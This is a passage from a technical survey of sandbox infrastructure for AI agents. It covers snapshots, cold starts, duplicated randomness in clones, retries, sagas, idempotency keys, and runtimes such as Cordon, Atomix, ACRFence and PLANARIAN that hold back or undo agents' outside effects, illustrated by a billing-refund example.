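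Automatic suspension can also interrupt a busy agent. According to AWS's *IdlePolicy*, the service measures idle time only by incoming traffic. A harness inside the machine mostly makes outgoing requests to its model, so AWS could suspend the machine in the middle of a task. It could also interrupt a long build that receives no incoming traffic. AWS advises customers to turn off automatic suspension for such work or allow a longer idle time.

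### State that survives a pause, a restore or a new start

Other providers save different things. Cloudflare's sandboxes can back up a chosen directory and restore it in a later session, even after days of inactivity (*Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK*, 23 February 2026). The customer can set an expiry date for a backup or restore it into several sandboxes at once. A backup would preserve the edited billing script overnight, but not the test server's cache. boxd, a smaller provider, offers two levels of suspension, the deeper of which costs less but takes longer to wake (*Suspend & resume*). E2B, one of the services in the DeltaBox tests, can also resume its microVMs from snapshots.

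The table shows what an agent can generally expect to find when it returns.

| Event | Files | Memory | Connections | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a machine that is still available | Kept, including leftovers | Kept | May still work | Kept, unless they have expired |
| Pause and resume | Kept | Kept | Saved, but the other end may have closed them | Kept, but may have expired |
| Restore of a directory backup | Only the chosen directory | Lost | Lost | Only those stored in the directory |
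| New machine from a memory snapshot | As they were in the snapshot | As it was in the snapshot | Saved, but probably closed | Any in the snapshot, shared by all its copies |
| New machine from a file image | As they were in the image | Empty | None | Any in the image's files |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. To save time, function services often reuse the same machine for the next call. If one call leaves a list of pending refunds in a temporary folder, a later call may find the list and treat it as its own. A developer who tests only on new machines would never see this problem.

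On AWS, all machines built from an image share its environment variables, so a payment key stored there is available to every session, even on a new machine. The run hook can instead receive a token meant for one machine. If the token expires while the machine is paused, the resume hook has to fetch another.

### Default network access

By default, a Lambda MicroVM can reach the public internet, according to AWS's *Networking*, so it permits most of the uploads that an egress rule should prevent. To restrict the traffic, or to reach a private invoice database, the customer can route it through a virtual private cloud (VPC), the customer's own private network within AWS, and apply rules there. Ordinary Lambda functions attached to a VPC lose internet access unless the customer adds a gateway, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot networking issues in Lambda*.

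The customer attaches a machine to a network when it starts and can't switch it to another while it is running. However, AWS lets the image build use a different network from the session, so the customer can install packages over the internet during the build and run the agent on a closed network from the start.

Cui reports that AWS blocks outgoing UDP traffic by default, which breaks domain-name lookups in containers that run inside the microVM. An agent that tests the billing script in Docker might mistake the failed lookups for a bug in the script and run many commands trying to fix it.

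### Cold starts

A cold start is the delay when no prepared machine is available. The provider must create the sandbox, load the language runtime and libraries, and initialise the program (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026, *Aquifer*). This can take seconds, often longer than the function itself runs. Providers commonly keep a machine for 10 minutes after a call in case another arrives, but its memory can't be used for other work during that time. In a record of Azure's function service, 80% of machines received 16 or fewer calls before they fell idle.

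Restoring a snapshot avoids most of the initialisation. Hu and colleagues found that 82.8% of the pages in their functions' snapshots contained only zeros, and that the functions regularly used 5.5% of all pages. A restore can therefore start by loading the pages the program is likely to need, then fetch the rest on demand.

Restores are still slower than storage speeds would suggest. In *Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design*, Holmes, Dinis and colleagues (2025) trace much of the delay to the operating system. A tool that restores a single process, such as CRIU, needs hundreds or thousands of system calls to rebuild the process's open files and threads. A virtual-machine snapshot avoids this, but it also restores the guest kernel, which then runs postponed housekeeping tasks that can delay the program by several milliseconds. Their system, Spice, adds kernel features for restoring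 a process in bulk and reduced the overhead to under 5 milliseconds.

The provider's other work can take much longer than these delays. In Classmethod's *I Tried Running a Flask App on AWS Lambda MicroVMs*, a machine took about 10 seconds to become ready, although AWS calls the launch "near-instant". One trial is weak evidence of typical times. A 10-second wait matters little for an agent that keeps the machine for an hour, but much more for a harness that requests a new machine for every script.

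### Readie and unseen code

A snapshot saves the most time if it already contains the libraries a script needs, but an agent often writes the script moments before running it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, agents imported new packages after their first turn. A provider could put every common package in one snapshot, but the snapshot would then take longer to restore for everyone.

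Readie prepares a small set of snapshots, each taken after Python has imported a different group of packages. For each script, it estimates the start-up time from each snapshot:

start-up time = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × snapshot size in MB + time to import the missing packages

The two constants come from 50 test restores. Suppose a 40 MB snapshot lacks one package that takes 0.3 seconds to import. The estimate is 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.30, or 0.74 seconds. A 200 MB snapshot that contains everything would take 0.32 + 0.62, or 0.94 seconds, so Readie picks the smaller one.

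Readie chooses which snapshots to keep by applying the same formula to 15,299 past scripts. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the snapshot that most reduces the total start-up time, until the storage budget is full or no snapshot would reduce the time further. Readie runs each script in its own gVisor container and deletes the container afterwards unless the agent has asked for a session.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested Readie on 832 scripts that a different agent had written without knowledge of the planning data. They compared it with three other methods:

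| Method | Total start-up time | Average per script |
|---|---|---|
| Readie | 0.43 hours | 1.9 seconds |
| A separate snapshot for each script's packages | 0.87 hours | 3.8 seconds |
| One large image with common packages on disk | 1.40 hours | 6.1 seconds |
| Installing packages on request | 4.59 hours | 19.9 seconds |

The separate snapshots are a hypothetical baseline, because nobody can prepare a snapshot for code that doesn't exist yet. They were slower mainly because few fitted on the local disk and the rest had to come from remote storage. In a test on more familiar scripts, with all 279 GB of snapshots stored locally, separate snapshots took 0.23 hours and Readie took 0.22. Readie's advantage is that it reaches about the same speed with a fourteenth of the storage.

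Start-up was still slower on unfamiliar code. It averaged 0.77 seconds on scripts that resembled the planning data, and the slowest 5% took at least 1.57 seconds. On the unfamiliar set, the slowest 5% took at least 7.07 seconds. All the scripts were Python data-science work, so an agent that compiles Java or installs a database server would probably gain less.

Sivaraman and colleagues also replayed recorded agent runs on 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Readie cut the total time from 4.40 hours with the benchmarks' own sandboxes to 3.35 hours, saving about 3.5 seconds per task. These totals exclude time spent waiting for the model, so the proportional gain for a user would be smaller.

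### SpecBox and the next sandbox

Some agent platforms run each tool in a separate sandbox, such as one for a browser and another for a database. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) measured start-up times for 32 such sandboxes. Most took 2 to 4 seconds, and a few took nearly 20. These platforms normally wait until the model has finished its reply before starting the tool's sandbox. SpecBox tries to predict which sandbox the agent will need and starts it earlier.

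While the model is still writing, SpecBox uses one program to look for words associated with each tool and another to compare the text with descriptions of the tools' uses. It starts a sandbox as soon as either finds a match. In a test, it started the right sandbox in 95% of runs. Requiring both programs to agree raised the rate to 100%, but the average wait rose from 124 to 394 milliseconds because the second program needs more text.

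SpecBox also looks one step ahead. It counts how often one tool has followed another and estimates the probability of each next tool as:

(times this tool came next + 1) ÷ (all recorded next steps + number of tools)

SpecBox prepares at most one sandbox this way, and only if the estimated probability is at least 0.6 and the sandbox is slow to start. The added terms keep the estimate low when there is little history. With 32 tools, even if the refund tool has followed the database tool all 10 times so far, the estimate is 11 ÷ 42, or 0.26. The refund tool would have to follow 46 times in a row before SpecBox prepared its sandbox on this evidence alone.

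When SpecBox predicts wrongly, it wastes memory but doesn't carry out an action, because it only prepares the sandbox and the tool waits for the agent's request. Starting a payment tool early, for example, doesn't issue a refund as long as the tool has no external effects during startup.

The researchers replayed 200 agent sessions on a 16-core server. At the highest load, 20 requests per second, all but the slowest 1% of sessions finished within 88.7 seconds, compared with 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on demand. Peak memory was 49.4 GiB, compared with 40.4 GiB when sandboxes started on demand and 80.6 GiB when every sandbox was kept running. The paper reports a 45.9% memory reduction relative to keeping every sandbox running, but these peaks imply about 39%.

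Besides prediction, SpecBox speeds up sessions by transferring large files through shared memory and by reusing earlier results when a new request to the same tool looks similar enough. Zhang and colleagues limit this reuse to tools that always return the same result for the same input. A query of the live invoice table doesn't qualify, because staff may have changed an amount since the last query. If a developer mistakenly marked that tool as reusable, the agent could correct invoices using old data.

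### Clones with the same random numbers

Starting many machines from one memory snapshot also copies values that should be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) lists identifiers, secrets and nonces (numbers that a program must use only once) among the values at risk. A random-number generator calculates its output from an internal state, so if the snapshot contains that state, every clone produces the same "random" numbers.

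Suppose two agents run in clones of one machine and each issues a $40 refund to a different customer. Each agent attaches a random idempotency key to its request, which lets the payment provider recognise repeated requests. If both clones generate the same key, the provider may treat the second refund as a repeat of the first and not pay the second customer. Tests that run each agent alone would not catch this error.

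Brooker and colleagues present two remedies. One, `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND`, lets a program mark memory for erasure when the machine suspends, which also keeps secrets out of the snapshot. The other, VmGenId, gives the guest an identifier that changes after a restore, so software can detect that it is running in a clone. AWS's *#snapsafe* (2022), a set of conference slides, describes the identifier as a random 128-bit number from a virtual device. Linux uses it to reseed the kernel's random number generator.

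That doesn't fix random number generators inside programs. Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) warned that these generators and any saved identifiers stay identical after cloning. Python's `random` module, for example, is seeded when a program imports it, so clones of a snapshot taken after the import produce the same numbers. Python's `secrets` module avoids the problem because it reads random data from the kernel on each call.

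AWS now tells customers to generate identifiers and secrets in the run hook, after the clone has started, and to use random number generators that draw on the kernel. It also supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Firecracker's documentation, in a copy hosted by CoCalc, recommends deleting saved random-seed files before taking a snapshot. It also notes that all clones share the identifier Linux creates at boot, so logging software that uses it to tell machines apart would mix up their records.

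A restored machine may also have a stale clock. If AWS saved the machine at noon and restores it at 3 pm, its clock may still read noon until it gets the current time from the host or the network. The agent could then write the wrong time in the "corrected on" column or use a token that expired at 1 pm. A run or resume hook can correct the clock before the machine accepts any commands.

### Deleting the sandbox and repeating the task

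Deleting a serverless machine does not undo a task's effects on other systems, although people often treat disposable sandboxes as clean because each task gets a new machine. In the billing task, deleting the machine, like deleting a container, removes the test server from step 2 but not the effects of steps 3 to 5. It also removes the edited script from step 1, unless the harness has saved a copy. The terminate hook can add another effect, such as a message to another service.

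In step 6, deletion removes that machine's copy of the API key, but other copies may remain in a directory backup, in the image the company uses for its next session, or with the model provider.

If the provider or the harness retries a failed task, a new machine can be more dangerous than the old one because it has no local record of the first attempt. Many function services automatically retry failed calls. Suppose a call updates the invoices, issues the refund and sends the email, then reaches its time limit before it can report success. The service treats the call as failed and runs it again on a new machine. The second run may subtract another $40 from each invoice, issue a second refund and send a second email.

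Session services have a similar problem because their callers retry. AWS advises callers to repeat a request after an internal error and to wait before repeating one that exceeded a rate limit. A 502 error can mean that the application inside the machine isn't responding. The caller can't tell from the error whether the application stopped before or just after it contacted the payment provider, so a harness that repeats every failed request would sometimes repeat a refund.

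Retries can also duplicate the agent. AWS's sample code repeats the request to create a machine after certain errors. If AWS created the machine but its reply was lost, the second request might create another. If the run hook starts the agent, two agents would then work on the same invoices.

The company can reduce these risks by recording progress outside the disposable machine. The "corrected on" column can do this for step 3 if the script changes the amount and the date in one transaction and skips any invoice that already has a date in that column. The column can't show whether the payment provider has issued the refund or the customer has received the email.

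## Delaying or reversing effects outside the sandbox

Before retrying the billing task, a harness can check the "corrected on" column to see which invoices the agent has already changed, but it can't take back an email. Even if the operator restores both the sandbox and the database to the moment before step 5, the message stays in the customer's mailbox. Restoring a program to an earlier state doesn't recall output it has already sent outside the system, which engineers who design recovery systems call the output-commit problem. The restored program may also contradict that output, for example by calculating a $35 refund after the agent promised the customer $40 in the first run.

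A system can hold an output until the work that produced it is no longer expected to be rolled back. Or it can send the output at once and, if something goes wrong, take a second action to cancel the effect.

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) called an action protected if the system can and must undo it when a transaction aborts, as with an ordinary database write. He called it real if nobody can undo it, as with operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. Gray's rule was to carry out real actions only after the transaction has committed. The device should also record that it has acted and ignore repeated commands. A cash machine that follows both rules doesn't pay out for a transaction that later fails, or pay twice because the network repeated a message.

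### Four classes of effect

An operator can sort an agent's effects into four classes:

- **Effects the system can hold back.** An outgoing email can wait in a queue. If the task fails, the system deletes the message and nobody outside ever sees it.
- **Reversible effects.** If the agent overwrites an invoice amount and the system has saved the old one, it can write the old amount back.
- **Effects that cost something to reverse.** A hotel may accept a cancellation but charge a fee.
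- **Irreversible effects.** Nobody can recall an email that the customer has read.

The same action can move from one class to another. For example, the system can delay an email, but the email becomes irreversible once sent.

Suppose the payment provider holds each refund for an hour, during which the company can cancel it. The refund in step 4 is then reversible until the provider pays it out. After that, the company can recover the money only by charging the customer again, which requires a working card and probably the customer's consent.

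Cancelling a refund twice has the same result as cancelling it once, so the harness can safely repeat a cancellation if the reply to it gets lost. Repeating the refund itself could pay the customer twice. A cancellation can still fail if it arrives too late. The email in step 5 can't be cancelled, and the customer may act on it before reading a correction.

Another problem with step 6 is that the harness can't wait until the task is finished to disclose the API key to the model provider, because the model needs the output of the read to continue.

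### Compensation and sagas

A compensating transaction corrects a committed one. In Gray's example, a company that has underpaid someone runs another transaction to pay the difference. He compared this to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an existing entry but add a new one to offset the error.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied compensation to long transactions, which tie up a database and delay other work. A saga divides a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, and other transactions can run between them. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

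As a saga, steps 3 to 5 would look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct the invoices | Write back the old amounts |
| 4 | Issue the refund | Cancel it while it is pending, or charge the customer again |
| 5 | Send the email | None, although the company can send a correction |

If the mail service rejects the email, the saga works backwards, cancelling the refund and then restoring the invoices. It cancels the refund first because restoring the invoices could allow a second refund while the first was still pending.

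A successful compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, because other people and programs may have acted in the meantime. The customer may have seen the pending refund and spent $40 in expectation of it. Cancelling the refund could then leave the customer's account overdrawn, and the company can't reverse the purchase. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) describes a method that has this limit even within a database. The method is designed to keep the effects of later transactions that read data the original transaction had changed. It guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the database would have reached if the original transaction had never run.

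The *saga pattern* page in arc42's software design reference warns that a compensating action can itself fail, so the system has to retry it and eventually alert a person. A slow request can also succeed after the system has given up on it. If a refund request times out, the harness may look for a refund to cancel and find none, and the provider may then process the request a minute later. The page also advises against placing an irreversible action early in a saga, when a later step could still force the saga to undo its work. The billing task already follows this advice by sending the email last.

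According to Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, many developers can write and test a saga, but few can write one that handles a server crash correctly. A crash can erase the program's record of which compensations it still has to run. They recommend durable execution, in which software records each completed step so that the workflow and its compensations continue after a restart. Two of them work for DBOS, which makes such software, but agents do face this problem because their sandboxes often disappear.

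### Idempotency keys and outboxes

If the connection drops before the provider replies to a refund request, repeating the request could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer without a refund. An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat the request, if the provider supports such keys. The harness attaches a key such as `refund-invoice-17-march` to the request, and the provider stores the key with the result. If the request is repeated with the same key, the provider returns the stored result without paying again. This applies Gray's rule about ignoring repeated commands to an online service.

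The idempotency key for a refund has to stay the same across retries and differ between separate refunds. A random key works only if the harness saves it somewhere that outlives the sandbox before sending the first request. Otherwise, a replacement machine will generate a new key, and the provider will treat the retry as a new refund. A key built from the invoice number and the reason avoids this, but it would also block a legitimate second refund for the same invoice and reason.

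Mail servers generally offer nothing equivalent. After a crash at the wrong moment, the harness has to risk either sending the email twice or not sending it at all. For a refund notice, sending it twice is probably better than not sending it.

A transactional outbox deals with a related problem, in which the database commits but the email never goes out, or rolls back after the email has gone out. The agent writes the email into an "outbox" table in the same transaction as the invoice corrections. If the transaction rolls back, the message disappears with the new amounts. If it commits, a separate program reads the table and sends the message. The refund request can wait in the same table. For one agent correcting invoices in one database, this probably provides most of the protection the company needs, without a special runtime for agents.

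### Undo and damage confinement in GoEx

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for undoing language models' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their runtime therefore lets the agent act first and lets the user undo the action afterwards. When an action can't be undone, GoEx relies on "damage confinement", which limits the harm a mistake can do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to a bank account.

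When a user wants to reverse a call to an outside service, GoEx looks for the reversal in a table of known ones and, if it finds none, has the model write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, for use in later calls. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model to be wrong "at most once", but even one error may be unacceptable if the call issues a large refund. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls it covers.

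GoEx can undo sending a Slack message by deleting messages, but only if it deletes the right number. For databases, it can either keep a transaction open until the user decides or run a reversal written by the model. It can first test the reversal on a small imitation of the database, which the model also creates. This should catch plain errors, but if the model is wrong about the real data, its test may contain the same mistake.

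GoEx can make email deletion reversible by saving a copy beforehand, but it can't unsend a message. For actions that can't be undone, it searches the user's prompt for the names of services and gives the agent only those services' credentials. A request to send a Slack message would release the Slack credentials but not the bank's. The billing request would presumably name both the payment provider and the mail service, so GoEx would release both sets of credentials, and the agent could still refund or email the wrong customer. Patil and colleagues present this as a first step and don't measure how often model-written reversals work.

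They also suggest that services offer a "dry run", which previews an action's result without carrying it out. The user could then judge the outcome without relying on an undo.

### Results, mutations and effects in Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, put more weight on holding effects back. Their system treats a whole task as one transaction and distinguishes three kinds of object:

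- **A result** is any value that a tool returns or the agent derives from one, such as a file's contents or a summary of them.
- **A local mutation** is a change, such as a write or deletion, that Cordon makes in a shadow copy of the workspace and can discard.
- **An effect** makes information or behaviour visible outside, as a message or an API call does. Cordon keeps it in an outbox until the transaction commits.

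Tracking results lets Cordon detect problems that can't be seen in any single tool call. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs and the message from the summary, so it can block the message if the channel isn't authorised to receive secrets. If the billing agent wrote another email after reading the configuration file in step 6, Cordon could link the email to the file, even if the email didn't quote the key exactly. But Cordon checks tool calls and leaves the harness's exchange with the model unchanged, so the model provider would still receive the key.

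Each outbox entry includes the destination, the content, its origins, any approval it needs and an idempotency key. After a crash, unsent effects stay in the outbox. Cordon resends an effect it had already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it records the effect for audit or compensation. This is a sensible default for refunds, where a delay usually does less harm than a duplicate.

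Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks such as leaking secrets or deleting many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing tools, such as prompt guards and output filters, prevented 14 of these actions, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 actions before commit.

The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, and a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45, so the results on ordinary tasks matter too. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a set of Terminal-Bench tasks, it scored 100% both ways. Cordon doesn't seem to block normal work, but the tests provide less evidence about harmful actions that nobody has written a rule for. Cordon also takes up users' time. When a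 user approved every request in the risky workflows, the average task took 31 seconds, compared with 26 without Cordon.

### The billing task in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding effects back with compensation, and also handles several agents working on the same resources. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies which resources a call touches, the class of its effect and how to reverse it. The harness groups calls into transactions.

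Suppose the harness puts steps 3 to 5 in one transaction, and the company can still cancel a refund within an hour. Atomix would handle them as follows:

1. The adapter for step 3 labels the invoice update reversible, so the update runs immediately. Atomix notes the version of each invoice the agent read, and the adapter supplies a way to write back the old amounts.
2. The adapter for step 4 labels the refund reversible at a cost. The request goes to the provider immediately, and the agent gets a real refund number.
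3. The adapter for step 5 labels the email irreversible. Atomix holds the message and tells the agent that it is queued.
4. After all three calls have returned, the harness **seals** the transaction, which means that nobody can add another read or effect to it. If a late one arrives, Atomix aborts the transaction.
5. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished, then checks that what the agent read is still current.
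6. Atomix commits by sending the email and accepting the invoice changes and the refund as final.

Without the seal, Atomix might send the email before the task had finished, and a later step could still fail. Staff can see the new amounts from step 3 before Atomix commits, whereas an open PostgreSQL transaction would hide them until it committed.

The wait in the fifth stage follows a commit rule. Atomix numbers calls in order, and these numbers are called epochs. Each resource has a frontier, an epoch before which the harness guarantees that all work on that resource has finished. A transaction *T* can commit only if:

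frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed

Here *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch in the transaction. If steps 3 to 5 have epochs 12, 13 and 14, every invoice they touch needs a frontier of at least 14. Suppose another agent started a transaction on invoice 17 at epoch 11 and is still waiting for its model. The harness can't move that invoice's frontier to 14 yet, so it holds the email. If the other agent then commits a change to the invoice, the invoice's version number goes up. Atomix finds that the billing agent's information is out of date, aborts the billing transaction and tries again. If the other agent gives up without changing anything, the billing transaction can commit.

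When a transaction aborts, Atomix discards the held email, cancels the refund and writes back the old amounts, in that order. If the hour has passed and the cancellation fails, Atomix marks the outcome as unresolved and reports it to the operator. *Always-On Agents* argues that outside commitments must remain traceable to the records that authorised them. This would help whoever has to resolve the refund by hand.

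The company could also hold back the refund until the commit, and Mohammadi and colleagues list money transfers among the irreversible effects. But Atomix would then have two effects to release, and it can only release them one at a time. If the provider accepts the refund and the mail service keeps failing, the transaction ends up partly committed. Atomix can't prevent this, because the two services have no way to commit together. Releasing the refund first is better, since a missing email does less harm than an email about a refund that failed.

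Atomix doesn't verify that the agent chose the right action. In one test, it committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions. When a check ran before each commit, Atomix committed none. For the billing task, that check could use the independent list of March overcharges.

### Tests with faults and invalid emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects.

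A second test covered emails that the system should have stopped. It included 100 trials for each of five induced task failures, including a tool error, a timeout and a stale read.

| Method | Clean successes under heavy faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% (17 of 30) | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% (16 of 30) | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 7% | 400 |
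| Try, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

Two other methods in the first test also scored between 0% and 7%. Atomix's result is close to the best possible, because the agent completed only 6 of 10 tasks when there were no faults.

The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is one task, which could easily be due to chance. In a larger test with fewer faults, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and replay in 61, which is also not a statistically significant difference. They differed more clearly in the email test, where replay sent the email again after tool errors and timeouts, whereas Atomix had not yet sent anything.

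The other methods' very low scores seem to depend on the test conditions. On WebArena, where agents use copies of real websites, the method with locks, a log and rollback reached 48% at the same fault rate, compared with 57% for Atomix. When τ-bench faults were less frequent and came in bursts, an agent with no transactions succeeded in 18 of 30 tasks and Atomix in 20. A 30% fault rate is also far higher than a company should expect from a working service. The researchers wrote simplified versions of the competing methods themselves, so the results don't show how a commercial workflow product would perform.

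The email result is stronger evidence. Atomix sent no invalid emails, and it wasn't simply blocking everything, since every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails, because the researchers had set them up to hold messages until commit. The result therefore supports holding irreversible effects in general more than it supports Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage over those two methods is convenience, since it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with roughly 30 and 50.

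### Wrong labels and calls that bypass the runtime

Atomix holds an email only if the adapter labels it irreversible. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. They also tested other adapter mistakes, with 200 trials of each. When adapters listed too few of the resources a call touched, conflicting changes got through in 66 trials. When adapters lacked a compensation, 35 effects remained. Listing too many resources caused no errors, but it makes agents wait for each other more often. A developer who isn't sure should therefore list more resources and hold the effect back.

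Some adapter labels are correct only for a time. A refund labeled reversible can no longer be cancelled after an hour, and it can't be cancelled at all if the provider stops allowing cancellations. Someone has to check the labels whenever a service changes its rules.

Atomix and Cordon also need complete mediation, meaning that every call with an outside effect must pass through the runtime. If the billing script contacts the payment provider directly, the refund tool's adapter never handles the request. The company can prevent this by giving the payment key only to the adapter or to a credential proxy, and by blocking the sandbox's other network routes. Cordon already runs commands without network access unless a tool declares a need for it.

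Mediating access to the invoices is harder because staff edit them with their own software. Those edits don't change Atomix's version numbers, so Atomix could commit a correction based on an amount that staff have since changed. The update itself should still check each invoice's current amount in the database.

### Tasks that need a real reply

Delaying an action can break a task if the agent needs the reply to continue. For example, an agent that books a hotel and then emails the guest needs a real booking number for the email, which it won't have while the booking is queued.

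Atomix avoids this problem for reversible actions by running them immediately. In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, the reservations return real confirmations, and only the email waits. If the task fails, Atomix cancels the reservations, and the company may have to pay a fee. Cordon holds outward-facing actions in its outbox until commit, so an agent that needs a booking number halfway through a task would probably have more trouble with Cordon.

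In the billing task, the email may have to include the refund number, which the agent won't have yet if the company delays the refund. The agent could leave a blank for the sending program to fill in once the provider replies. Or the harness could commit the refund in one transaction and write the email in the next, but then a failure in the second wouldn't undo the first.

Neither solution works when the agent needs a person's answer. Suppose the agent has to ask the customer whether to return the $40 to their card or credit it to their next bill. The customer can't answer an email that is still in the outbox. The company has to send the question, perhaps after someone approves it, and accept that a later rollback can't recall it.

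A placeholder reply can also mislead the agent. The agent might take "queued" to mean "sent" and tell its user that the customer has been informed. Or it might look for the message in the sent folder, find nothing and write another. Neither system caused a general loss on the ordinary τ-bench tasks, but neither paper reports a test designed for this problem. The harness should at least label held actions clearly and tell the agent afterwards whether they went ahead.

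## Resuming after a rollback

Suppose the payment provider accepts the refund in step 4, and the sandbox crashes before the agent sends the email. The operator restores the sandbox and the conversation to a checkpoint from just after step 2. The agent now has no record of the refund, but the provider still does.

For the agent to continue safely, three things have to agree:

- **Files and processes** must come from the same moment, which a consistent checkpoint ensures.
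- **Local and remote state** must match. If the sandbox returns to a time before the refund, someone has to reverse the refund or tell the restored agent about it.
- **The model's context and its environment** must match, so that the model doesn't rely on files, invoice amounts or payments that have since changed.

Even a checkpoint of every process can't guarantee the second agreement, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out.

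### A second refund in different words

In the first run, the agent requests a $40 refund for invoice 17 with the reason "March overcharge" and a random idempotency key, `a41f`. After the restore, it finds the same overcharge and requests $40 again, but with the reason "billing correction for March" and a new key, `c97e`. The provider has never received that key, so it pays the customer a second time, and each refund looks legitimate in the ledger.

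*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with a bank transfer. It argues that the usual protections rely on a caller repeating its request exactly, whereas a language model writes the request again from scratch. Even at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output, rounding differences in the graphics processor can change the new request.

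A key built from the invoice number and the model's own wording of the reason would also change, but a correction number the company assigned to the invoice before the task began would stay the same.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code, with the open model Qwen3-32B, against simulated services that included a bank able to recognise repeated keys. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint duplicated an action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often it happens in practice. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n.

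Single-use credentials cause a different problem. Suppose a manager approves the refund by issuing a token that works once. The agent uses it, and the operator then restores a checkpoint in which the agent still holds the token and has no record of using it. If the payment service keeps a list of used tokens, it rejects the second refund, but the agent may mistake the rejection for an ordinary failure and ask the manager for a new token.

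A service that checks only a token's signature would accept a used token again. In the researchers' tests, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded against such a service, while one that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. The service has to keep this list itself, so that restoring the agent can't erase it.

### ACRFence's log of irreversible calls

ACRFence is a proposed proxy between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as request IDs and times, and compares those that indicate the call's intent, such as the amount and recipient.

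| Call after the restore | ACRFence's response |
|---|---|
| $40 to the same customer, with a new key | Returns the saved reply from the first refund and doesn't contact the provider |
| $40 to a different customer | Blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires the agent to open a new branch explicitly |
| Any call with the used approval token | Warns the agent that the token has been used |

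The saved reply contains the real refund number, so the agent can go on to write the email. Opening a branch is riskier because a branch in ACRFence is a new label for the agent's line of work, and the payment provider still has only one ledger. If the agent had already refunded $40 and opened a branch to refund $35 instead, the customer would receive $75 in total. A company should probably have a person approve any new branch that moves money.

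Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but haven't yet implemented or tested ACRFence. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls. It might mistake a legitimate second refund of $40 for a repeat. Where the company can identify each correction by number, comparing those numbers exactly seems safer than relying on a model's judgement.

### Statepoints in PLANARIAN

PLANARIAN, the runtime that Guo and colleagues built, tries to undo remote changes along with local ones. It saves **statepoints**, each containing a snapshot of the sandbox's files and processes, a position in a log of remote calls, and a description of the state. To create one, PLANARIAN waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox and saves all three parts. If any part fails to save, it treats the statepoint as invalid.

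Remote calls pass through a proxy that makes them reversible. When the agent updates the 200 invoices, the proxy copies the old rows, then runs the update and records which rows it affected. The proxy does all of this in one database transaction, so the update can't take effect without a saved copy of the old amounts.

To roll back, PLANARIAN stops the sandbox, undoes the remote calls made after the restore point in reverse order, and restores the files and then the processes. The harness then appends to the model's context a notice describing the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point. The agent can also read these descriptions before rolling back to choose where to return.

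This remote recovery works only if every remote change goes through the proxy and the proxy has a way to undo it. The prototype can undo only SQL operations and rejects requests it can't reverse. If the refund tool used the proxy, PLANARIAN would block the refund until a developer had written a compensation for it.

PLANARIAN also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which isn't true of the billing task. If a colleague cancelled invoice 19 after the agent's update, writing back the saved row would probably reinstate the invoice.

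Parallel attempts require the remote service to support branches of its own, as Neon and Dolt do. PLANARIAN can start several sandboxes from one statepoint, but it doesn't let them use a service that offers only compensation, because they would all be changing the same rows.

### PLANARIAN's game scores and overhead

Guo and colleagues had an agent play three games for 100 steps each to test whether it benefits from choosing its own rollbacks. When the agent lost, it could return to an earlier statepoint or continue from the reset game. With PLANARIAN, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as without state management, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft.

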